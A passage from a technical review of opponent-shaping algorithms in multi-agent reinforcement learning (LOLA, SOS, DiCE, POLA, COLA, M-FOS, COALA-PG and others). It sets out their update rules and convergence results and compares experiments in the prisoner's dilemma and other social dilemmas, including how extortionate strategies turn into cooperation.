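At a fixed point of a game, both agents' own gradients, $\nabla_1 V_1$ and $\nabla_2 V_2$, are zero, so naive learners that reach it stay there. The anticipation term, $\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_2$, also vanishes because it contains $\nabla_2 V_2$. The shaping term, $\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2)\,\nabla_2 V_1$, usually does not. It contains $\nabla_2 V_1$, the effect of the counterpart's parameters on agent 1's value, which may be nonzero even when agent 1's own gradient is zero. A LOLA agent therefore keeps changing its parameters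 to influence the counterpart's update. If both agents do this, both can end up worse off than at the fixed point. Letcher and colleagues call this arrogance and built a small example of it, the tandem game.

Restoring the anticipation term does not cure arrogance by itself, since the full version of LOLA contains the same shaping term. Its value becomes clear when the shaping term is switched off. Without shaping, the truncated rule is just naive learning, and naive learners spiral outwards in the matching-pennies game with $V_1 = uv$ and $V_2 = -uv$. The full rule without shaping is LookAhead. If both agents use step size $\alpha$, for their own steps and for their forecasts, one round of LookAhead multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

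$$1 - \alpha^2 + \alpha^4.$$

This is below one for every $\alpha$ between zero and one, so the agents spiral inwards. The anticipation term stabilises their updates.

Letcher and colleagues also defend LookAhead as a model of a single round. The counterpart can't see agent 1's new parameters until the next round, so its current step can't depend on them. In code, this means wrapping the forecast in a stop-gradient operator $\perp$, which leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant during differentiation. A LookAhead agent maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \perp\!\Delta\theta_2)$. As a result, it has no forward influence, and LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

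### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues combine the two rules in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). They use a partial stop-gradient, which lets through a fraction $p$ of the derivative of the counterpart's step. The resulting update is

$$\text{own-gradient} + \text{anticipation} + p \times \text{shaping}.$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives LookAhead and $p = 1$ gives full LOLA. At each step SOS computes two values of $p$ and uses the smaller.

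The first prevents arrogance by keeping the update from turning against LookAhead. Stack both agents' updates into one vector, with $g_0$ for the LookAhead direction and $s$ for the shaping terms. If $s^\top g_0$ is positive or zero, shaping does no harm and $p_1 = 1$. Otherwise

$$p_1 = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{a\,\lVert g_0\rVert^2}{-s^\top g_0}\right\},$$

where $a$ is a constant between zero and one. Suppose each agent has one parameter, with $g_0 = (1, 1)$ and $s = (-2, -1)$. Full shaping would give $(-1, 0)$, which points away from where LookAhead is heading. With $a = 0.5$ the formula gives $p_1 = 1/3$, and the update becomes $(1/3, 2/3)$.

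The second value, $p_2$, makes the shaping term fade near a fixed point. Let $g$ be the vector formed by stacking each agent's own gradient. If $\lVert g\rVert$ is below a threshold $b$, then $p_2 = \lVert g\rVert^2$, and otherwise $p_2 = 1$. With $b = 0.1$ and $\lVert g\rVert = 0.05$, $p_2$ is 0.0025, so only 0.25% of the shaping term remains.

The convergence proofs concern stable fixed points. A fixed point is stable if, after any small displacement, the agents' own gradients do not, to first order, point away from it. Letcher and colleagues prefer this criterion to Nash equilibrium because some equilibria are poor solutions. For example, if $V_1 = V_2 = -uv$, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, yet both agents could gain without limit by moving in opposite directions.

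"Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games" proves that LookAhead and SOS both converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and the step size is small enough. If SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point. With random starting parameters, both rules also almost surely avoid strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction of escape. The proofs assume that gradients are exact, returns are three times differentiable, the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at the fixed point, and every agent follows the rule. Since $p$, the weight SOS gives to the shaping term, depends on both agents' gradients, it is set by the training program and one agent could not choose it alone.

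The largest test of SOS was training a generative adversarial network on a mixture of Gaussian clusters. In such a network, a generator learns to imitate data while a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from real examples. Both networks had six layers of 384 units. With SOS, the generator's output covered all the clusters within 8,000 training steps. With naive learning, it collapsed onto some of the clusters and hopped between them, and LookAhead was much slower than SOS. However, LOLA also learned the mixture, so this experiment supports shaping in general more than SOS in particular.

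Later work showed that LOLA and SOS can fail when the step is large. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove in *COLA* that both methods diverge in the $uv$ game from every non-zero start once the step size exceeds one. They also tested the methods on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and a crash is the worst outcome for both. When the agents assumed large steps by the counterpart, SOS and Taylor-expanded LOLA agents crashed. LOLA agents that differentiated $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$ directly, without the expansion, swerved. Chicken was the only game in which Willi and colleagues found that the expansion changed the outcome.

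### Differentiating a sampled update

With exact returns, a program can carry out the counterpart's update and differentiate the result. This fails with sampled games, for a reason that also arose with FoPO. The loss in an ordinary policy-gradient program contains the log-probabilities of agent 2's actions and a list of recorded rewards. Nothing in it depends on $\theta_1$, so the program computes a zero derivative of agent 2's update with respect to $\theta_1$, even though agent 1 affects which games are played and therefore which rewards are recorded.

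Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, restore the missing dependence by multiplying each reward by a factor that always equals one. For the reward at time $t$ the factor is

$$B_t = \exp(\tau_t - \perp\!\tau_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of everything both agents have done up to $t$. The exponent is zero, so $B_t = 1$ and the objective keeps its value. But the program treats the second $\tau_t$ as a constant, so the derivative of $B_t$ is $B_t \nabla \tau_t$, which is exactly the term that says how a change of policy would alter the chance of that reward. Since $B_t$ appears again in its own derivative, differentiating a second time also works.

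Applying this to agent 2's return, first with respect to $\theta_2$ and then with respect to $\theta_1$, reproduces the original LOLA paper's estimator of the mixed second derivative. That estimator includes the product terms behind threats and promises, and FoPO leaves those terms out.

The resulting algorithm, LOLA-DiCE, has the following steps:

1. Copy the counterpart's parameters.
2. Simulate games between agent 1 and the copy, and move the copy one gradient step up the counterpart's return. Repeat this $K$ times.
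3. Simulate games between agent 1 and the updated copy.
4. Differentiate agent 1's return in those games with respect to $\theta_1$, through the simulated updates as well, and take a step.

The anticipation term needs no separate formula, because agent 1 evaluates its return against the updated copy. Agent 1 must know the counterpart's parameters and rewards and be able to simulate the game.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 150 rounds per game and batches of 64 games, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate. The original sampled LOLA did not learn stably with 64 games and had needed far larger batches. This comparison, over five runs, is the best evidence that treating the counterpart's update exactly can reduce the data needed. But Foerster and colleagues also subtract a baseline to reduce noise, and they found it essential for accurate estimates, so it may account for some of the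 improvement.

Sampling noise remains a weakness. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the original objective cannot use baselines when estimating higher derivatives, and replaces it with one built on advantage estimates, which can reduce variance in exchange for some bias. LOLA-DiCE also became unreliable with larger policies, for a reason unrelated to sampling.

### Measuring steps in behaviour

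Suppose one network sets the probability of cooperating to $\sigma(\theta)$ and another sets it to $\sigma(2\phi)$. When $\theta = 2\phi$, the two behave identically. But the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is twice as large, and a change in $\phi$ has twice the effect inside the sigmoid, so one gradient step with the same step size changes behaviour four times as much. This dependence on how the policy is parameterised is an error, and it enters LOLA twice, in the agent's own step and in its forecast of the counterpart's step.

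Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, show that the consequences go beyond the speed of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, a reversible change of coordinates that left every policy available stopped LOLA from ever finding tit-for-tat. FoPO has part of the same problem. Its correction contains the squared length $\lVert\nabla r_2\rVert^2$, which changes when one rescales the counterpart's parameters, even if the counterpart replies exactly as before.

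Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes. Agent 1 chooses its new parameters $\theta_1'$ to maximise

$$V_1\big(\theta_1',\ \theta_2'(\theta_1')\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi_{\theta_1}, \pi_{\theta_1'}),$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two policies, such as the KL divergence. The counterpart's response $\theta_2'(\theta_1')$ solves a problem of the same form: it maximises $V_2(\theta_1', \theta_2')$ minus $\beta_{\text{in}}$ times the change in the counterpart's policy. Parameters affect these expressions only through the policies they produce. If each maximum is unique, agents that behave the same before the update therefore behave the same after it. LOLA is what remains after replacing each objective with its first-order approximation and each policy difference with a squared distance between parameters.

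Both problems are usually too hard to solve exactly. POLA-DiCE, the practical version for sampled games, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on agent 1's problem and, for each of those, a fixed number of steps on the counterpart's problem. With only one step on agent 1's problem and no penalties, POLA-DiCE reduces to LOLA-DiCE.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on recurrent networks that remember the whole history of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives both agents 0.665, so mutual cooperation is worth 0.33 each and mutual defection nothing. Over ten runs, POLA-DiCE agents almost always learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected with high probability against an opponent that always defects. LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect unconditionally. In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE agents came close to the cooperative maximum of one third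 of a point per step, while LOLA-DiCE agents soon took every coin they could.

### Replacing the naive counterpart

All these methods still forecast the counterpart's step by assuming that it does no shaping of its own, so when two LOLA agents train together, both forecasts are wrong. An agent could instead assume that its counterpart is a LOLA agent, then that it is a LOLA agent expecting a LOLA agent, and so on. Each level needs higher-order derivatives than the last, and Willi and colleagues show that the sequence need not converge.

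Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the sequence and looks directly for a pair of update functions that are correct about each other. Let $f_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be agent 1's step and $f_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ the counterpart's. The pair is consistent if

$$f_1 = \eta\, \nabla_1 \big[V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + f_2)\big], \qquad f_2 = \eta\, \nabla_2 \big[V_2(\theta_1 + f_1,\ \theta_2)\big]$$

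for all parameters. In words, each agent takes the best small step given how the other will really respond. Willi and colleagues represent $f_1$ and $f_2$ by neural networks, sample many pairs $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and train the networks to shrink the gap between the two sides. This takes no more than second derivatives, but it requires both agents' payoff functions and parameters. Only then do they use the learned functions to train agents.

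COLA helps when the forecast steps are large. In matching pennies with $\eta = 10$, the gap was 0.002 for COLA, compared with 0.06 for LOLA and 6.56 after four levels of reasoning. With $\eta = 1$, the four-level version was more accurate than COLA.

Their ultimatum game shows that a better forecast can change which split the players reach. Player 1 splits \$10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and player 2 accepts or rejects an unfair split (a rejection leaves both with nothing). Let $q$ be the chance that player 2 accepts. A fair offer earns player 1 \$5 and an unfair one earns $8q$ on average, so the fair offer earns more only if $q$ is below five eighths. A naive player 2 always drifts towards accepting, since \$2 is better than nothing. It has a reason to refuse only if it considers how refusing will affect what player 1 learns. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only method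 that consistently reached the fair split. At low rates, every method ended with the unfair one.

COLA did less well on the prisoner's dilemma. At a high look-ahead rate it reached nearly the best total payoff with a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, but at a low rate it defected like the other methods. Consistency also doesn't prevent arrogance. Researchers had suspected that LOLA moves away from stable fixed points because it wrongly assumes a naive counterpart, but Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can do the same. This strengthens the case for methods like SOS, which restrain the shaping term instead of trying to make it more accurate.

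For zero-sum games, mutual best responses have a closed form. In CoPO, Prajapat and colleagues let player 1 choose the step $\Delta\theta_1$ that maximises

$$\Delta\theta_1^\top \nabla_1 V_1 + \Delta\theta_1^\top D\, \Delta\theta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\Delta\theta_1\rVert^2, \qquad D = \nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1,$$

while player 2 chooses $\Delta\theta_2$ in the same way with the opposite aim. Solving the two problems together gives

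$$\Delta\theta_1 = \alpha\,(I + \alpha^2 D D^\top)^{-1}\left(\nabla_1 V_1 - \alpha D\, \nabla_2 V_1\right).$$

The last bracket is the player's own gradient plus the anticipation term, because $\nabla_2 V_2 = -\nabla_2 V_1$ in a zero-sum game. The inverse shortens the step where the players affect each other strongly. In the $uv$ game, the update with this inverse divides the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \alpha^2$ in every round, whatever the step size, whereas naive learning multiplies it by $1 + \alpha^2$.

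In a simulated car race where cars could block each other and collide, agents trained with CoPO won almost all of 10,000 races against agents trained with naive gradients. The naive agents caused collisions about 95 times as often. Player 1 must know player 2's parameters, but it can get player 2's payoffs by negating its own.

The advantage does not carry over to games of mixed interests. Willi and colleagues prove that, outside zero-sum games, the first two terms of CoPO's series of reasoning steps give LookAhead rather than LOLA, contrary to what Prajapat and colleagues state. Consistent with this, the general-sum form of CoPO defects in the prisoner's dilemma, even at a high look-ahead rate.

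### Looking several updates ahead

An agent that plans for the counterpart's next update might also plan for its own. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu et al., 2020) presents Meta-MAPG, which accounts for both by choosing starting parameters for agent 1 to maximise its total return over a chain of $L$ updates by both agents. The counterpart's starting policy varies, and agent 1 does not see it.

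For a single update, write $\theta_1'$ and $\theta_2'$ for the parameters afterwards. With exact gradients, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d V_1(\theta_1', \theta_2')}{d\theta_1} = \underbrace{\frac{d\theta_1'}{d\theta_1}\, \nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1', \theta_2')}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\frac{d\theta_2'}{d\theta_1}\, \nabla_2 V_1(\theta_1', \theta_2')}_{\text{peer learning}}.$$

The peer-learning part is the shaping term, evaluated after the update. The own-learning part captures how agent 1's starting point affects its own later policy. It also contains the anticipation term, because it uses the gradient at the counterpart's new parameters. Over a longer chain of updates, every update contributes to both parts. When games are sampled, a further term credits agent 1's first actions with later returns.

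The $uv$ game shows what happens without peer learning. With step size $\alpha$ the two parts are

$$(v - \alpha u) \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha(u + \alpha v).$$

Suppose agent 1 starts at $u = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.75$, the value Kim and colleagues used. Its return after one update is $0.75v^2$. If it trains on the own-learning part alone, it stops at $v = \alpha u$, where its return is zero. Training on both parts raises the return to about $0.81v^2$. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the agent without peer learning also got worse results as training went on.

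Kim and colleagues then trained agents for the prisoner's dilemma against counterparts that began either mostly cooperative or mostly defecting. Both sides updated after every 64 games. Meta-MAPG's total reward over the chain was 13.77, against 6.13 for a version without peer learning. With counterparts unlike those in training, Meta-MAPG scored 11.12 and the other version 7.60. Meta-MAPG gained its advantage by cooperating at first and defecting once the counterpart had begun to cooperate. In a further comparison, removing the own-learning part also reduced the reward, which is direct evidence for keeping more than the shaping term.

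Peer learning added little in a cooperative task, where two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated running robot. Kim and colleagues explain that the agents share one reward, so the counterpart is already learning to do what helps its partner. Cooperative RSA, one of FoPO's two training games, also has a shared reward.

A later analysis of Meta-MAPG, *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to influence. It started learners from a 21-by-21 grid of policies in the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary policy gradients reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the starts and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. The peer-learning part accounted for the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, methods with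 peer learning succeeded in 32–37% of runs, compared with 8% for both ordinary policy gradients and own learning alone.

The two ablations measured different things, so they support Wang and colleagues' decision to keep only the shaping term less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues measured reward against a counterpart that keeps adapting, while Shcherbinin and colleagues measured which equilibrium the learners reach. Shcherbinin and colleagues also confirm Letcher and colleagues' complaint that a permanent shaping term moves the point where learning stops, so they phase out the whole correction once the agents are near a good equilibrium and finish with ordinary policy gradients. This is safe only where ordinary gradients converge. They don't converge in games like matching pennies, so an agent that stops shaping there still needs the anticipation term.

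### What full differentiation costs

Like CoPO, these methods can use matrix-vector products instead of the full matrix of second derivatives, which reduces the computation that critics usually object to. With DiCE, a program computes each product by taking the inner product of the vector with the gradient and differentiating the resulting number.

Memory use and simulation are harder to reduce. To differentiate through $K$ updates, the program must store the intermediate results of every one. For a model with eight billion parameters, each extra copy of the weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting stored activations. LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE also simulate new games after every imagined update, whereas FoPO reuses recorded dialogues. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both demands and outline a version of POLA closer to PPO that would train repeatedly on the same games.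 The difficulty with COLA is that its learned update functions take both agents' parameters as input, which is manageable in its matrix games, where each agent has one to five parameters. Willi and colleagues leave larger settings to future work.

A second objection is that real agents rarely know as much about each other as these methods assume.

| Method | What agent 1 must know about the counterpart |
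|---|---|
| SOS | payoffs, parameters and current gradient |
| LOLA-DiCE | parameters and rewards |
| POLA-DiCE | policy and rewards |
| COLA | payoff function and parameters |
| Meta-MAPG | parameters and rewards, during training only |
| CoPO | parameters |

The standard reply is opponent modelling, in which agent 1 trains its own copy of the counterpart to predict the actions it observes. The copy may behave like the original but have different weights, which is a problem for LOLA, whose update depends on the weights, but not for exact POLA. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, POLA-DiCE agents did about as well with a learned copy as with the real parameters in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game. Meta-MAPG's performance fell more with a learned copy, though it still beat the version without peer learning. Observed actions also don't directly reveal the counterpart's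 rewards, which agent 1 still needs in order to predict what the counterpart will learn.

In the self-play that Wang and colleagues use, the designers have access to the counterpart's weights and rewards, because one set of weights plays both roles and they choose the rewards. The remaining objections to full differentiation in that setting are the memory it uses and the compute needed to generate new dialogues. Nobody in this line of work tested either at the scale of a language model, as their policies ranged from a single parameter to small neural networks.

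Adding players creates a further difficulty. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested one agent using LOLA with DiCE alongside two to four naive learners in four kinds of social dilemma. LOLA's advantage in total welfare over a group of only naive learners shrank as the number of players grew. The advantage also shrank for SHAPER, which learns from returns across many of its co-players' updates without differentiating through them, but SHAPER still achieved higher welfare than LOLA in most of the games.

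## The case for estimating influence from returns over many updates

Differentiating through the counterpart's update requires a model of how the counterpart learns. Agent 1 does not need this model if it keeps playing while the counterpart learns, because its influence then affects its own later rewards. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) based their method, M-FOS, on this idea in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. They objected that LOLA and its successors anticipate only a few of the counterpart's updates, rely on noisy second derivatives, and treat other shaping agents as naive learners.

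### The meta-game

A trial consists of many episodes of the ordinary game. After each episode, the counterpart updates its parameters in its usual way. Agent 1 keeps its own parameters fixed until the trial ends, then updates them to increase its total reward over a trial. The next trial starts with a fresh counterpart.

Lu and colleagues call this the meta-game. Its state consists of both agents' current policies, a move is agent 1's choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. As long as the counterpart's learning rule stays the same from trial to trial, agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem, even though the counterpart's policy changes, and can use PPO or any other standard method.

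A short derivation shows why an ordinary policy gradient over the trial already contains the influence. Take a trial of two episodes. Let $\tau$ be the record of the first episode, $R_1(\tau)$ agent 1's return in it, and $\Delta(\tau)$ the step that the counterpart computes from that record. Agent 1's expected return over the trial is

$$J(\theta_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R_1(\tau) + V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta(\tau))\big].$$

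Once the record exists, the counterpart's step no longer depends on $\theta_1$. Agent 1's parameters affect the step only by making some records more likely than others. If $P(\tau)$ is the probability of a record, then $\nabla_1 P = P\, \nabla_1 \log P$, and the gradient is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)}_{\text{first episode}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta(\tau))\big]}_{\text{second episode}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta(\tau))\, \nabla_1 \log P(\tau)\big]}_{\text{influence}}.$$

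The influence term multiplies the log-probability gradients of agent 1's actions in the first episode by agent 1's return in the second. Agent 1 can estimate this term just by playing both episodes and adding up its rewards.

This is the same influence that LOLA calculates. Suppose the counterpart's step is small and is, on average, a true gradient step, so that $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(\tau)] = \eta \nabla_2 V_2$. Expanding $V_1$ around $\theta_2$ turns the influence term into

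$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_1 \log P(\tau)\, \Delta(\tau)^\top\big]\, \nabla_2 V_1 = \eta\, (\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2)\, \nabla_2 V_1,$$

which is the shaping term. The same expansion of the middle term gives the own-gradient and anticipation terms, so the trial gradient truncates nothing. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, prove a version for any number of updates. It differs from LOLA-DiCE's objective in two ways: it allows for the noise in the counterpart's steps, and it counts agent 1's return after every update instead of only after the last one.

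This method is simpler, but it gives Agent 1 noisier estimates. A single action usually has little effect on the return several episodes later, so Agent 1 needs many trials to separate that effect from everything else that changes the return.

### What M-FOS and Shaper remember

In matrix games, M-FOS uses a small network, the meta-policy, that takes both agents' policies from the last episode as input and outputs agent 1's policy for the next episode. For the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the input is ten numbers and the output is five. M-FOS therefore needs no model of the counterpart's learning, but in these games it does require access to the counterpart's policy. In the Coin Game, the meta-policy instead takes only the record of the last episode's games as input and outputs a vector, which a second network uses as an extra input when choosing moves.

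Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS on trials of 100 updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which got −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner, which got −1.52. The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS achieved this by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner had learned to cooperate, and then alternating between grudging reciprocity and plain defection faster than the learner's gradient steps could adapt.

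M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with a genetic algorithm. When they trained it with PPO, it learned to cooperate with LOLA, and each scored about −1. They tried both methods for each pairing and reported the better result.

When two M-FOS agents train together, neither has a fixed learning rule, and the meta-game has the same problems as any other game between two learners. To address this, Lu and colleagues started with naive counterparts and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Agents trained this way mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01.

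Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified the design of M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They distinguish history, what has happened so far in the current episode, from context, what has happened across the episodes of a trial. An agent needs history to reward or punish a recent move, and context to see how the counterpart is learning. M-FOS divides the two between its networks, and its context goes back only one episode. Khan and colleagues' agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when the trial ends.

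Two tests show how Shaper benefits from context, the memory it keeps between episodes. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart stopped learning after two episodes, so the best response was to stop shaping it and start exploiting it. Shaper made the switch and averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was wiped between episodes. The second test used matching pennies. Wiping the memory cut Shaper's score from 0.5 to zero when episodes lasted two rounds, but made no difference when they lasted 100, presumably because one long episode reveals enough about the counterpart.

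Khan and colleagues also tried a much larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two agents meet, each one's mix of tokens sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners earned 5.6 each per episode, while Shaper earned 22.4 and its naive counterpart 21.5. Early in each trial, Shaper picked up most of the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, so its counterpart could mainly try out cooperation.

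Results from the Coin Game are weaker evidence of shaping. Khan and colleagues found that an agent without memory did at least as well as Shaper in this game, because the positions of agents and coins often show who just took what. Some trained agents grabbed every coin before a new learner could reach one, which kept the learner from learning at all.

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies instead of policy gradients. Evolution strategies try random variations of the network's weights and move towards the ones that earned the most over a trial. On the token game, M-FOS scored 15.5 when they trained it this way and 7.4 with policy gradients. Evolution strategies do not use information about which action led to which reward, so they ought to be less efficient. Meulemans and colleagues found an error in the policy-gradient version that may explain why it did worse.

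### Giving each action the right credit

The error concerns batches. A reinforcement learner usually plays $B$ games in parallel and averages what it learns from them, because one game is too noisy. A single action by agent 1 therefore has only about $1/B$ as much effect on the update as it would with one game, but the update then changes the counterpart's behaviour in all $B$ games.

Meulemans and colleagues include a batch of parallel games in the meta-game. The same counterpart plays against agent 1 in $B$ parallel games for $M$ episodes of $T$ rounds and updates after each episode. Agent 1 maximises its total reward over all $M$ episodes, averaged over the games. It uses one network for every game, and in each game the network receives only that game's history, including earlier episodes, so the trained agent can also play a single game against another shaping agent.

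Applying the policy gradient theorem to this problem gives their estimator, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients):

$$\nabla_1 J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{l=1}^{MT} \nabla_1 \log \pi_1(a_l^b \mid h_l^b) \left(\frac{1}{B}\, N_l^b + \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} L_l^{b'}\right)\right].$$

$a_l^b$ is agent 1's action at step $l$ of game $b$, and $h_l^b$ is everything the agent has observed in that game. $N_l^b$ is the reward the agent still collects in game $b$ before the current episode ends, and $L_l^{b'}$ is the reward it collects in game $b'$ in all later episodes. Until the counterpart updates, an action can affect only its own game, so the estimator credits the action with the remaining reward from that game's episode, $N_l^b$. After the update, the action can affect every game, so the estimator also credits it with the later rewards $L_l^{b'}$ from all games.

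Suppose the counterpart learns from four parallel games. In one of them, agent 1 takes an action that lowers its total reward for that episode by 2 points. Through the counterpart's update, the same action raises agent 1's later reward by 1 point in each of the four games. The net gain is 2 points over four games, or 0.5 per game, so agent 1 should take the action more often. The table shows the credit that three rules would assign to the action.

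| Rule | Credit for the action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −2/4 + (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +0.5 | more likely |
| M-FOS | −2 + (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = −1 | less likely |
| Ordinary policy gradient, each game by itself | (−2 + 1)/4 = −0.25 | less likely |

M-FOS averages the later rewards correctly but does not divide the current episode's reward by $B$, so immediate losses count four times too much. The ordinary policy gradient weights the current episode correctly but misses the gains in the other three games. Both mistakes overweight the current episode relative to later ones by a factor of $B$, which was 16 in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. When they measured the two parts of the gradient during training, the part from later episodes was vanishingly small under both rules.

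Lu and colleagues' paper does not explain how M-FOS handles batches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the public code. The error in that rule does not affect M-FOS's best-known results in matrix games, because those used exact returns instead of sampled games.

Meulemans et al. (ICLR 2025) call COALA-PG the first unbiased policy gradient for shaping that needs no higher derivatives and accounts for other agents that learn from batches of noisy games. LOLA-DiCE needs higher derivatives, M-FOS's update rule is biased, and Shaper does not use a policy gradient. "Unbiased" here means that the estimate is correct on average for the kinds of learners encountered in training, though it can still be very noisy. The prisoner's dilemma experiments also used PPO, which clips the estimate and reuses each batch four times, so the updates were not strictly unbiased.

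### Two experiments with sampled games

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. A trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. When they faced only naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents that used either of the faulty rules. They rarely defected early in a trial, which taught the counterpart to cooperate, and then exploited its cooperation towards the end. M-FOS agents defected from the start.

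Meulemans and colleagues then trained groups of four shaping agents, each of which met a naive learner in three quarters of its trials and another shaping agent in the rest. No agent knew which kind it was facing. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and still extorted the naive learners. LOLA-DiCE agents also learned to cooperate. Groups that used M-FOS's rule or the ordinary policy gradient ended in mutual defection. But the M-FOS agents were able to cooperate when paired with COALA-PG agents, and both sides averaged 0.85 out of a possible 1.

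The larger test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a grid of 20 cells with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple is worth one point to whoever picks it. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and no apples grow while three or more cells are dirty. Each game begins with three dirty cells, so nobody can pick an apple until someone cleans. Each player is better off if the other does the cleaning. A player can also zap the other, which works 90% of the time at close range and freezes the victim for five steps.

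Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents again earned more than agents with either faulty rule. They taught the naive learners to zap less and clean more. The naive learners also earned more than they did against M-FOS agents. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than the other shaping agents did. These results come from five runs per method.

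The mixed CleanUp-lite experiment is a weaker test of long-run shaping than it seems, because each trial had only five episodes. A naive learner starting from scratch would have learned almost nothing in that time, so Meulemans and colleagues started each naive learner as a copy of a current shaping agent.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues studied why agents that learn to exploit others would end up cooperating. Using exact gradients in the prisoner's dilemma, they found that a shaping agent learns extortion when it faces only naive learners. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the counterpart's best option but gives its user most of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

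As in the first section, the counterpart gains by cooperating more whenever agent 1's reciprocity exceeds one half, and tit-for-tat's reciprocity is well above that. Suppose agent 1 instead returns cooperation with probability 5/7 and never cooperates after a defection. Its reciprocity is then 5/7, so a naive counterpart still learns to cooperate. Once the counterpart always cooperates, agent 1 earns $2 - 5/7 = 9/7$ per round, three times the counterpart's $2 \times 5/7 - 1 = 3/7$.

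Two agents with this strategy do badly against each other because each returns only part of the other's cooperation, which shrinks to almost nothing. But both have a reciprocity above one half, so each gains by cooperating more, and their gradients move them toward cooperation. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other. This also explains why Lu and colleagues' schedule worked, since it had M-FOS agents train first against naive learners and then against each other.

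Naive learners are essential because in a group made up only of shaping agents, nobody updates during a trial, so the returns contain no information about how behaviour affects learning. Such groups stayed in mutual defection. In mixed groups, shaping agents that almost always defected at first still learned to cooperate, because rewarding a naive learner's cooperation increased their own returns. Even tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium there, since shaping agents could shape naive learners faster by departing from it slightly. With the strategies they settled on, the shaping agents still cooperated fully with each other.

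Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's cooperation in the same way. LOLA models its counterpart as a naive learner, which gives it an incentive to extort. But the simulated learner starts from the real counterpart's parameters, and the real counterpart is another LOLA agent. After one or two simulated updates, the learner still behaves much like that agent, so LOLA is in effect also training against another extortioner. After 10 or 20, it has become an ordinary naive learner, and only the incentive to extort remains.

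The experiments support this account. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead and earned little when they looked far ahead. A new naive learner trained against the policy of an agent that looked 20 updates ahead learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which shows that the policy was extortionate and did not simply defect. Adding back each far-sighted agent's ordinary gradient against its actual counterpart improved its results.

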